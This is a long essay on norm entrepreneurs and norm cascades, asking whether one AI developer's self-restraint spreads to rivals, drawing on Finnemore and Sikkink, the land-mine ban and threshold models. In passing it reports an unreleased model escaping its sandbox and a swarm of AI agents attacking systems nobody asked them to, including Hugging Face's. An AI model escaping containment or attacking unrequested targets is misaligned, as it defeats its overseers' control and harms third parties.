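# Norm entrepreneurs and norm cascades: whether one AI developer's self-restraint spreads to its rivals

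## How one company's restraint could spread to others

When one AI company accepts a limit on its own work that puts it at a disadvantage, its rivals can accept the same limit, ignore it, or use the time to get ahead. Which they would do, and when, became a practical question in 2026. In November, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off training its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Scholars of international relations have long studied the similar problem of how a rule of conduct that a few people favour gains acceptance among most of the world's governments.

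### The companies at the frontier

Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three "frontier champions" in the United States with a changing group of dozens in China. The strongest models on sale in late 2026 come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

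It is less clear where the group ends. Arena is a website where people vote between anonymous answers from different models. In the week of 16 to 22 November, Google held the top three places, Meta came fourth and Anthropic's newest model seventh, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, stood 22nd but was only 39 Elo points behind first place, a gap at which voters would prefer the leader about 56 times in 100. Votes measure taste more than ability, and the order can change on particular skills. Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched its own Mythos models at exploiting software flaws. The number of companies that would have to follow a limit therefore depends on which capability it covers.

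A standard can spread among states even if some of them reject it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, point out that the ban on land mines spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty. In a group of three or four companies, one refusal removes a quarter or a third of the members, and if a single badly guarded model could do great harm, one company outside the limit may be enough to defeat its purpose. But so few companies can also watch each other closely, and each one that adopts the limit makes a large difference.

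### Norms and commitments

A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for a given kind of actor. For example, armies treat medical staff as neutral, and people condemn an army that does not. This condemnation separates a norm from a habit or a useful technique. Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for justifications. American officials explained why they had to keep using land mines in South Korea, and without a norm against the mines they would have had nothing to explain. An AI norm might be that a developer tests each new model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before releasing it. If a company skipped the tests and felt it had to give reasons, that would be some evidence that the norm existed.

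A norm entrepreneur is an actor that tries to persuade others to adopt a new norm. The neutrality of army medics, for example, goes back largely to Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. Anthropic has tried to play a similar part. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes good risk governance in this field as "exportable". Dunant had no army, but Anthropic competes with the companies it hopes to persuade, and they may suspect it of seeking an advantage. However, unlike Dunant, Anthropic can follow the rule itself and show that a competitor can survive doing so.

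A norm cascade is the rapid spread of a norm in which each adopter adds to the pressure on the rest. Women's suffrage is a standard example. Twenty countries adopted it in the just over 80 years before 1930, and about 48 more did in the next 20 years. Finnemore and Sikkink treat the cascade as the middle stage of a norm's life cycle, between its emergence and when people stop arguing about it.

AI companies have put many of their proposed norms into safety frameworks, which are their published policies for testing models for severe risks and responding to any they find. Anthropic's current framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), pairs levels of capability with protections. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep filters on dangerous exchanges, control who may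 use the model without the filters, and pay outsiders to look for ways to get past them.

A unilateral commitment is a promise of restraint that holds whatever rivals do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one in September 2026, when he announced that the company would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asked governments to require the same of other developers, but he did not make Anthropic's promise depend on their doing so.

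A conditional commitment holds only if rivals restrain themselves too. Anthropic makes one in an appendix to its policy, covering "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research itself. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection and will delay its own development until it can. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model. That delay would last as long as safety requires, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

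Both promises require Anthropic to know what is happening inside other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information. The evaluators matter partly for this reason, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. A commitment that one company makes alone could therefore make conditional commitments workable later.

Early safety frameworks relied on if-then promises that if a model had a certain dangerous capability, the developer would put certain protections in place and delay if it had to. These promises depended on the model's capabilities and did not mention competitors. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, participants debated whether such wording had bound a company to pause alone. One participant thought it would be odd to read in an unwritten exception for cases where others carried on. The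 distinction matters because a developer can change which measures it commits to taking alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic had once presented as unilateral commitments some of the measures it now only recommends to the whole industry.

### Four routes to the same behaviour

Suppose one developer adopts a limit, and a year later all its rivals observe it too. The first developer may have caused this or had nothing to do with it. There are at least four ways it could have happened.

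One way restraint could spread is through imitation under social pressure. Rivals follow because their staff, customers, journalists or own leaders now expect it of a responsible developer, and each company that joins makes the remaining ones look worse. A possible case came in September 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Such a statement is good evidence of pressure but weaker evidence that the company's practice has changed.

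Companies can also negotiate a limit, which each accepts in exchange for the others' acceptance, whether or not it believes the limit is right. Amodei's September plan also includes negotiation, with developers in democratic countries agreeing on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law is an obstacle to some such agreements, and Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver from the US government. Agreement is also hard for other reasons. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicted that OpenAI would learn how difficult it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

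The law can also compel rivals to act with restraint. California's SB 53, a state law on the safety of frontier models, applies to companies whether or not they want to follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic keeps its compliance documents for such laws separate from its voluntary policy, which helps outsiders distinguish legal obligations from voluntary commitments. If governments made embedded evaluators compulsory, as Amodei asked, their presence in every company would show that his lobbying had worked, but not that rivals had come to share the norm.

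Lastly, companies can act alike without copying each other if they respond separately to the same event. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI did not need a rival's example to do this. Amodei gave an incident at OpenAI as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it. If they all did so, they would behave alike because the same incident had alarmed them.

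Restraint spreads through a norm cascade only when companies imitate one another under social pressure. How restraint spreads affects how long it is likely to last. A negotiated limit is at risk as soon as one party suspects another of cheating, and a legal limit as soon as the legislature changes its mind. Restraint that follows a scare may fade as people forget the scare. A norm is also vulnerable, because a company can quietly stop caring what others think, but a norm does not need a treaty or a regulator to begin.

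In practice the routes overlap. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that writing a norm into formal rules often helps a cascade to start, because the rules define what counts as a violation. Within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, the same few companies faced a recent accident, a rival's public example, talk of an industry agreement and calls for legislation. Similar conduct alone cannot show which of these influenced them. Better evidence would be the order in which the companies acted, the reasons they gave and, most importantly, what they did once the law no longer applied or the alarm had faded.

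### The race to the top and the case against it

Anthropic's founders bet that restraint would spread. Amodei calls this a race to the top, the claim that one developer's visible safety practices lead its rivals to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can prove by its own conduct that careful development is workable, and that "market-like forces" can then push its competitors the same way. He distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. His main example is recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says that those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice.

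The essay describes more than a norm cascade. Amodei expects other companies to adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques, which they might do simply because the techniques work. He also expects the company's public analyses of risk to improve society's oversight of the industry, which could lead to legislation. A race to the top could therefore partly succeed even if no rival felt obliged to follow Anthropic's example.

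Amodei says that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, because it has more influence over the others. A company further back can still use it, with less effect. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical reply, argues that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz considers this a poor trade, because even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate, and sees less reason to accept it if a company can influence others from second place. Much then depends on how much extra influence the lead provides, which Amodei's essay does not measure. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic's pace of development was twice that of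 the year before, but this figure does not show whether Anthropic sped up the rest of the field, which might have accelerated anyway.

In an October reply to a critic, Amodei listed nine commercially costly decisions by Anthropic, several of which Constantin (2026) described in *I take responsibility*. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February but kept them from general release until June, while it strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks this probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. The episode is decent evidence that Anthropic will accept commercial losses for the sake of restraint, but not that any rival followed. One item on the list suggests that rivals may exploit restraint instead of copying it, since they sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

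The opposing view is that competition punishes whichever developer restrains itself first. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes this argument about a proposed code for how researchers report and check safety claims. A laboratory that adopts the code alone pays for extra documentation and adversarial testing, while its competitors avoid that expense and keep the speed that brings funding, staff and market position. Navaie's remedies all rely on outsiders to change these incentives. Conferences could refuse papers that ignore the code, funders could pay for the testing, and regulators or public buyers could ask for compliance. Navaie infers the disadvantage to early adopters from incentives without measuring it, and a reporting code is a much smaller burden than a delayed model.

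Anthropic has accepted a version of the same argument. The introduction to its policy warns that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it adds that this has not yet happened. 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest model in September and had suffered a real competitive setback as a result. Companies have some reason to advertise their sacrifices, so the disclosure is weak evidence of how large the setback was. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman had said beforehand that a shift towards safety would have drawbacks but would be worthwhile to keep up confidence in American developers. Concern for how others see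 the industry is the sort of motive on which a cascade depends.

The two sides disagree about what happens to a company that does not follow. Amodei's view is that it loses recruits, customers and good press, while the opposing view is that it gains the months and customers that the restrained company gave up. Both can be true at once, and the balance probably differs from one practice to another. Publishing a risk report takes little effort, so mild pressure may be enough to spread it, but it may not be enough to make a company hold back a model for half a year. Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it promises to learn from its rivals. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so.

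## The life cycle of a norm

Social pressure has led governments to give up weapons and to let women vote, though often after decades of achieving little. Finnemore and Sikkink give the best-known account of how such pressure builds, drawing mainly on campaigns for women's rights and for limits on warfare. They divide the life of a successful norm into emergence, cascade and internalization. Different people drive each stage for different reasons, so the last adopters may not share the motives of the first.

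The term "norm cascade" comes from American legal scholarship. Sunstein (1996), in *Social Norms and Social Roles*, argued that many social arrangements are more fragile than they look because they depend on norms that people may have little allegiance to. If people keep up a custom mainly because they expect others to, a norm entrepreneur who reveals how few of them like it can set off a rapid change. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig studied the example of duelling in the American South. A gentleman who refused a challenge lost his honour, whatever he privately thought of duelling. Laws that barred duellists from public office let him refuse honourably, out of duty to the public. An AI company that dislikes the pace of competition but fears looking weak might welcome a similar excuse.

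### Emergence

Norm entrepreneurs begin by persuading people that something they take for granted is wrong. Henry Dunant and his colleagues had to talk military commanders out of treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. A new norm always competes with older ones, and its promoters may have to violate those older norms to get a hearing. Suffragettes broke the windows of government buildings, refused to pay taxes and went on hunger strike.

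Finnemore and Sikkink find it very difficult to explain the motives of norm entrepreneurs without reference to empathy, altruism or belief in an ideal. But they also think that many entrepreneurs act in what they have come to see as their own interests, and plan as carefully as lobbyists do. Their distinguishing aim is to change what other people want. On this account, a company that stands to profit from a norm can still be a norm entrepreneur.

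Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some build one for the purpose, as the campaigners against land mines did. Others work through a standing organisation that has money and some leverage over poorer states, such as the United Nations or the World Bank. But a standing organisation has other business, and its staff filter what it promotes. Norms about relieving poverty met resistance from the World Bank's many economists because nobody could quantify many of the costs and benefits. Ecologists trying to clean up the Mediterranean did better, persuading governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. Campaigners can rarely force powerful states to do anything, so they have to rely on information and on access to journalists and decision-makers.

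### Tipping and cascade

Emergence ends at a tipping point, when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink offer two tests for recognising this point. They call both tentative, because nobody had yet explained why norms tip or shown how to predict when they will.

One test of whether a norm has reached its tipping point is how many states have adopted it. Norms rarely tip before about a third of all states have done so, which was roughly the share that had given women the vote by 1930. The other test is whether the critical states have joined, meaning those the norm needs to achieve its purpose. A state that neither made nor used land mines could not be critical to a ban on them. A state can also be critical because others admire it, as many admired South Africa under Nelson Mandela.

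Until 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from a suffrage movement at home, but after 1930 some governments did so without any. This change is better evidence of a tipping point than the speed of adoption alone, since separate national campaigns might all succeed at about the same time by chance. The equivalent among AI companies would be a developer that adopted a safety practice even though none of its own staff had asked for it.

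In the cascade that follows, the early adopters press other states to join, with help from campaigners and international organisations. Finnemore and Sikkink think that comparing this process to a contagion makes it sound too passive. Governments praise states that adopt the norm and criticise those that refuse, sometimes backing the criticism with sanctions. The Red Cross helped states teach their soldiers the first Geneva Convention, and it recorded and publicised violations.

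Governments respond partly because foreign disapproval can hurt them at home, where citizens compare their government with others and notice what others say about it. Governments also want to show that they belong to a group, and leaders want other people to think well of them. The evidence for these last two motives comes largely from psychology. In some experiments, people said plainly false things to avoid disagreeing with a group. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that generalising from individuals to states is difficult, though they cite research in which leaders changed significant policies because they cared about their reputation on human rights. Generalising from individuals to a company with a dominant chief executive may be easier.

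This kind of pressure depends on identity. At the tipping point, enough states have adopted the norm to change what people expect of, say, a liberal state or a European one. A government that does not care about being either has little reason to give in. Similarly, a norm for "responsible" AI developers will most affect companies that want that reputation.

### Internalization

A norm is internalized when people follow it without considering the alternative. Few governments now debate whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful. At this stage laws, bureaucracies and professions are the main carriers of the norm, and habit is the main mechanism. Medical schools, for example, teach doctors to value life above all else. As professionals staff more government departments, policy increasingly reflects the values they learned in training. Repeated cooperation on technical tasks may have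 a similar effect, because people who work together come to trust each other without thinking about it.

An internalized norm is powerful but hard to detect because people do not discuss it. Finnemore and Sikkink note that many norms never reach a tipping point, let alone become internalized.

### Which norms succeed

Many campaigners for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but the temperance campaign never reached a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink collect several hypotheses about why only some norms do.

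Norms tend to spread from states that others regard as successful, and most of the early leaders on women's suffrage were Western. Military power seems to matter less. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to give women the vote, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. The adopters' standing may matter too, since states that are unsure of their reputation have more to gain from a new norm. This is one explanation for why Japan has been more open than Germany to international norms about refugees.

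The content of the norm may also matter. Norms against bodily harm to vulnerable people succeed across cultures, especially when the chain from cause to effect is short, and so do norms of equal legal opportunity. Norms against smoking gained strength when people learned that second-hand smoke harms bystanders. The political scientist Richard Price doubts that content explains so much. He points out that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many other weapons, yet only they have attracted such a prohibition. If content does matter, AI safety norms are at a disadvantage, because the chain from a skipped test to a catastrophe is long and disputed, and campaigners have no equivalent of photographs of children maimed by landmines.

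New norms also spread more easily if they resemble accepted ones. The prohibition on chemical weapons benefited from an older ban on poison. Campaigners often have to create the resemblance themselves. Opponents of female circumcision made little progress under that name, partly because many societies value male circumcision. They gained support after they renamed the practice genital mutilation and presented it as violence against women.

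Finally, timing can help a norm spread. A war or a depression discredits the ideas that people blame for it, and they look for new ones. Finnemore and Sikkink suspect that norms have also begun to spread faster. The cascade of women's suffrage alone took about 40 years, whereas the norm against violence toward women went from emergence to cascade in less than 20.

These hypotheses are easier to apply after a norm has succeeded than before, because almost any successful norm had an admired supporter, resembled an older norm and followed a recent crisis. Finnemore and Sikkink offer them as ideas to test.

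### The ban on land mines

The campaign against anti-personnel mines moved unusually fast. By the mid-1990s, talks at the United Nations had produced only modest limits, because every state had to agree and the heaviest users of mines would not. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of voluntary groups, wanted a complete ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, held a conference in Ottawa with 50 states and 24 observers. He ended it by inviting governments to come back fourteen months later and sign a finished treaty (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

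By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban. Britain and France, which both made mines, backed it in the middle of the year. In October the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize. On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. (Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 ratifications, but nearly all the countries had only signed and still had to ratify.) Support had roughly doubled in seven months, after a third of states and some critical ones had joined.

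The mine ban fits the model well, but Axworthy's deadline complicates the comparison. If a host fixes a date for signing, signatures will cluster on that date even without peer pressure. It is also unclear when the norm tipped. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest elsewhere that a treaty's entry into force can serve as a proxy for critical mass, since treaties specify how many states must ratify first. The mine ban entered into force on 1 March 1999, more than a year after the rush of signatures that critical mass is supposed to set off.

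Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that the cascades against land mines and cluster munitions began earlier than the model implies. In her account, the early adopters acted more to gain leadership and praise than to copy their peers or escape criticism. She also argues that norms can take off because great powers oppose them. The United States, Russia and China all opposed these two bans, which presumably left more room for middle-sized states such as Canada to stand out.

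According to Global Rift, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines. The mine ban also seems to have influenced some states that rejected it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the United States made no new land mines after the 1990s, used the banned types in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave them to nobody until 2024. Cost or military usefulness could explain part of this restraint.

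### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries leave the treaty, and Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April. All of them cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined and had used mines extensively in Ukraine. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025), the three Baltic states filed their withdrawals on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The withdrawals, the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, took effect after a six-month wait, in December 2025 for the Baltic states, on 10 January 2026 for Finland and on 20 February for Poland.

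Ukraine, also a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty until the war ends. The treaty does not allow suspension during a war, and the other members rejected the move. In December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic limits on American use of mines.

Five states left the treaty and Lebanon joined, so membership fell only from 166 to 162, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The damage is much larger by the test of critical states, because those that left are among the states with the strongest military reasons to use mines, and new members such as Tonga and the Marshall Islands do not make up for their loss. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to make millions.

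The withdrawals are hard to square with the model's third stage, because the governments that left had openly debated whether to use mines, and people do not debate a norm they have internalized. One explanation is that these governments had never internalized it. Delval and Rogers (2025), in *Legality and Reality*, note that Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined in 2004 and 2005, and Finland and Poland ratified only in 2012 or later. All five became members after the cascade, when pressure to conform was strongest, and the Baltic states did so around the time that they entered NATO and the European Union. States that join a treaty mainly to be accepted by other members may leave once acceptance no longer seems to depend on it. The other explanation is that the governments had internalized the norm and a nearby war reversed this. An observer in 2020 could not have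 used the model to tell which explanation was true, because a government that has internalized a norm behaves the same way as one that has merely had no reason to break it.

The norm still had some force. The five governments used the treaty's exit procedure and gave reasons, and at least 22 other members expressed deep concern. But the official response was mild. The members' final report expressed "regret", and New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Some delegations acknowledged that the departing states had real security concerns. Criticism is one of the main ways adopters hold each other to a norm, and it loses much of its effect when the critics sympathise.

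The withdrawals may reflect a shared threat rather than a cascade in reverse, in which each departure makes the next one easier. All five states faced the same threat and could have reached the same conclusion separately, and the joint recommendation suggests coordination more than imitation. No country away from Russia's neighbourhood has followed them, which also points to the threat as the cause.

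### Criticisms of the model

Some critics suspect that the approach is circular, because scholars see states give up mines, infer a norm against mines, and then cite the norm to explain why states gave them up. Finnemore and Sikkink respond by looking for evidence of norms in states' justifications, such as the American ones for keeping mines in South Korea, and treating behaviour separately. This works if scholars do it consistently. *What Isn't a Norm?* (2019) argues that they now rarely define "norm", and that a stricter definition would help them compare like with like. Even when used carefully, the method works best in the middle of the life cycle, because people don't justify themselves before a norm exists or once nobody thinks of breaking it. Any norm among AI companies would now be in that middle stage.

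Others object that the model assumes the stages run in one direction and the norm stays the same throughout. Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True (2012), in *Rethinking the Life Cycles of International Norms*, studied the promotion of gender equality through the United Nations. They argued that norms often spread because they can mean different things to different people, so their content keeps changing as they spread. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence (2025), in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, add that rules and everyday practice can change separately. Most outside observers think that United Nations peacekeeping has changed markedly, while peacekeepers often see continuity. But Finnemore and Sikkink never said that a norm must complete the cycle, and they expected established norms to face new competitors. The stages are much more useful for identifying which pressures to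 look for at a given time than for forecasting.

Amitav Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, objected to treating the promoters of a norm as active and its recipients as passive. He compared two proposals that reached the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in the 1990s. Its members accepted the idea of cooperative security, which came largely from Europe, after reshaping it to suit their informal way of working. They rejected a proposal to comment on each other's internal affairs because it clashed with their long-standing rule of non-interference. Acharya concluded that local people decide what a foreign norm will mean and choose the parts that strengthen their existing beliefs. Finnemore and Sikkink had already written that fit with older norms matters and that domestic politics filters international ones, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. But it affects what counts as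 success, because two AI companies may both adopt "external testing" when one gives outsiders months of access and the other gives them a few days.

In *Contested Compliance* (2004) and later books, Antje Wiener went further and argued that no norm has a settled meaning. People bring different experience to the same words, and they dispute what the words require whenever they apply them. Wiener thinks such disputes are normal and can make a norm more legitimate if the people it affects can take part. If so, an argument over a norm is poor evidence that the norm is failing. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argued in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020) that disputes over how a norm applies to a particular case need not weaken it and may strengthen it, while disputes over whether the norm is right at all tend to weaken it. The states that left the mine treaty were disputing whether an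 absolute ban was right for countries in their position.

The model also explains little about organised opposition. Alan Bloomfield (2016), in *Norm Antipreneurs and Theorising Resistance to Normative Change*, calls those who defend an existing practice against a new norm "antipreneurs". Existing rules and institutions favour them, they can often win simply by causing delay, and the burden of proof falls on those who want change. Petrova's account of land mines is a partial reply, because great-power opposition seems to have helped that campaign. But Canada could proceed without the United States because a ban without American membership still removed tens of millions of mines. It would be harder to proceed without a leading AI developer that opposed a limit.

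Decline has attracted the most attention recently. *Death to Norms* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, pointed out that the life cycle model stops at internalization and that scholars had written far less about how norms collapse than about how they arise. It drew attention to Ryder McKeown's *Norm Regress* (2009), which extends the model to cover decline, using the prohibition of torture in the United States after the attacks of September 2001 as its case. Officials challenged a norm that had seemed beyond argument, and its defenders had to make a case for it again. *How Norms Die* (2014) also examines American policy on torture, as well as on assassination. Fazal and Gunitsky, in an essay also called *How Norms Die*, add that challenges at the edges of a norm can weaken it without anyone attacking it directly. A developer that tested each new model slightly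 less thoroughly than the last would be an example.

Panke and Petersohn tried to specify when a norm disappears. If its challengers are stronger than its defenders, they argue, its fate depends on how precise it is and how stable its surroundings are. When circumstances change, people can reinterpret a vague norm but must either keep or abandon a precise one. The mine ban fits this account. The treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and permits no reservations, so a government that wanted even a few along its border had to leave. Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear and specific norms are more likely to be effective, but they do not discuss the possibility that the same clarity makes a norm more likely to break when conditions change. An AI company writing a safety policy has to choose between a precise promise it may later have to abandon and a vague one it can never clearly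 break.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022) reply in *Why norms rarely die* that claims of norm death are factually wrong and theoretically misleading. The record on mines supports them so far, since 162 countries still accept the ban and others have joined. Their point is less reassuring for a norm whose purpose depends on a few members. The mine ban can survive as a norm while Poland and Finland manufacture mines, and an AI norm could survive even if one developer ignored it.

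### Companies as norm entrepreneurs

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about states, and mentioned companies mainly as targets. In a footnote they cite a campaign in which environmentalists pressed McDonald's directly over its plastic-foam sandwich boxes. Annegret Flohr, Lothar Rieth, Sandra Schwindenhammer and a colleague (2010), in *The Role of Business in Global Governance*, argued that corporations can also be norm entrepreneurs. By this they meant companies that help create and develop shared standards, and don't just follow other people's rules or behave well themselves. Anthropic meets this definition because it asks rivals and governments to adopt its practices.

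The model needs several changes before it fits companies. A threshold of one third means little in a group of three or four, where the first adopter alone may reach it. Esteem also works differently among competitors, because a company that praises a rival's caution helps promote the rival's product, whereas a government lost nothing by praising Canada for banning mines. Petrova's early adopters wanted to be seen as leaders, and AI companies may want the same, which is roughly what Amodei's race to the top relies on. But the reward is smaller for companies that follow, because they have to credit a competitor with the idea. The esteem of the researchers whom all these companies try to recruit may influence them more than the esteem of their rivals.

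Frontier developers also differ from governments in relying on investors. A government that gives up a weapon can pay for the consequences out of taxes, with no risk that shareholders will leave. A developer needs outside capital to train its next model, and its investors can compare it with its rivals at any time. Investors do not always oppose restraint, because an accident or a lawsuit would cost them money too, but they probably make expensive limits such as long delays even harder to spread.

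AI companies also lack most of the organisations that hold states to their promises. Members of the mine treaty meet every year and can criticise each other on the record. A member that wants to leave must give six months' notice, and its withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war, which is when it would most want to use mines. A company can usually rewrite its own safety policy as soon as its leaders agree to, even during a race with a competitor. The industry has an association, the Frontier Model Forum, but the companies founded it themselves, and no independent body has the role that the Red Cross has in war. Unlike states, however, companies have governments above them that can turn a norm into law and enforce it.

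Women's suffrage cascaded in much of the world before any international organisation had written it into rules, so the lack of such bodies need not stop a norm from spreading among AI developers. But anyone could see whether a country let women vote, whereas rivals and the public cannot see how thoroughly a company has tested a model, so they can hardly praise or blame it for its testing.

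## Formal models of tipping, and what they require of a few AI developers

Finnemore and Sikkink described how norms tip but conceded that nobody had explained why. Sociologists and economists had already built mathematical models of a simpler problem, in which each actor's choice between two options depends on how many others have chosen each one. These models show which mixtures of motives allow a cascade and which rule it out, and some of the results for small groups are surprising. The models leave out persuasion, history and most of what distinguishes a norm from a habit, and they cannot predict what an AI company will do because nobody can measure their inputs.

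### Thresholds

An actor's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before it will. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes it as the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs, and uses a riot as the main example. Someone in an angry crowd may throw a stone if fifty others are already doing so, because the police cannot arrest everyone, but not if only five are.

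Granovetter imagines a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

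Let r(t) be the share of the group that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). If 60% of the crowd is rioting now, the rioters in the next period are everyone with a threshold of 60% or less. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been met is already taking part. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for a cascade to reach all N members of a group. For every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L members must have thresholds of L or less. The altered crowd fails this test at L = 1, since only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

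A group's average threshold is therefore a poor predictor of what the group will do. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As the standard deviation grows, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. Granovetter could offer no sociological reason for the jump. Macy and Evtushenko point to a more extreme case, a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. All of them are eager to act, but nobody ever does because each waits for someone else to go first. An industry could be stuck in the same way if every developer would gladly follow a rival's restraint but none would go first.

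Large groups can escape such traps by accident. Macy and Evtushenko let people occasionally act against their own thresholds, either joining too early or dropping out for no good reason. In groups of 100, these mistakes made success almost certain under conditions where most cascades had failed, because sooner or later somebody happened to fill the gap. They helped much less in groups of ten, where the share of members taking part after 100 rounds still had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across groups, compared with 27 when nobody made mistakes. Macy and Evtushenko conclude that the organiser of a small group has to make sure that the instigators turn up. There are fewer than ten developers at the AI frontier, so the exact thresholds of one or two companies could decide the outcome.

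Actors also give some people more weight than others. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man will riot if half the crowd does, and 48 of the 100 people have joined. If he counts each friend twice, and 15 of his 20 friends are among the rioters, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. An AI developer may likewise give its closest competitor several times the usual weight and a distant one almost none.

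### Six developers

Suppose six AI developers, A to F, are deciding whether to adopt a costly safety limit. A will adopt it even if no one else does. B wants one other developer to go first, C wants two, and so on up to F, which wants all five others to go first. A adopts the limit, B follows, and within six rounds all six have adopted it. If B instead wants two others to go first, only A adopts the limit.

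If the developers start with their original thresholds and an accident frightens the whole industry, lowering every threshold above zero by one, all six adopt the limit. They would do so even if B's original threshold had been two. The table gives the four cases, and its last column shows what would have happened if A had never adopted the limit.

| Case | Thresholds of A to F | Total adopters, round by round | Adopters without A |
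|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 |
| B more reluctant | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, then no change | 0 |
| Original thresholds, after the accident | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 6 | 5 |
| B more reluctant, after the accident | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 0 |

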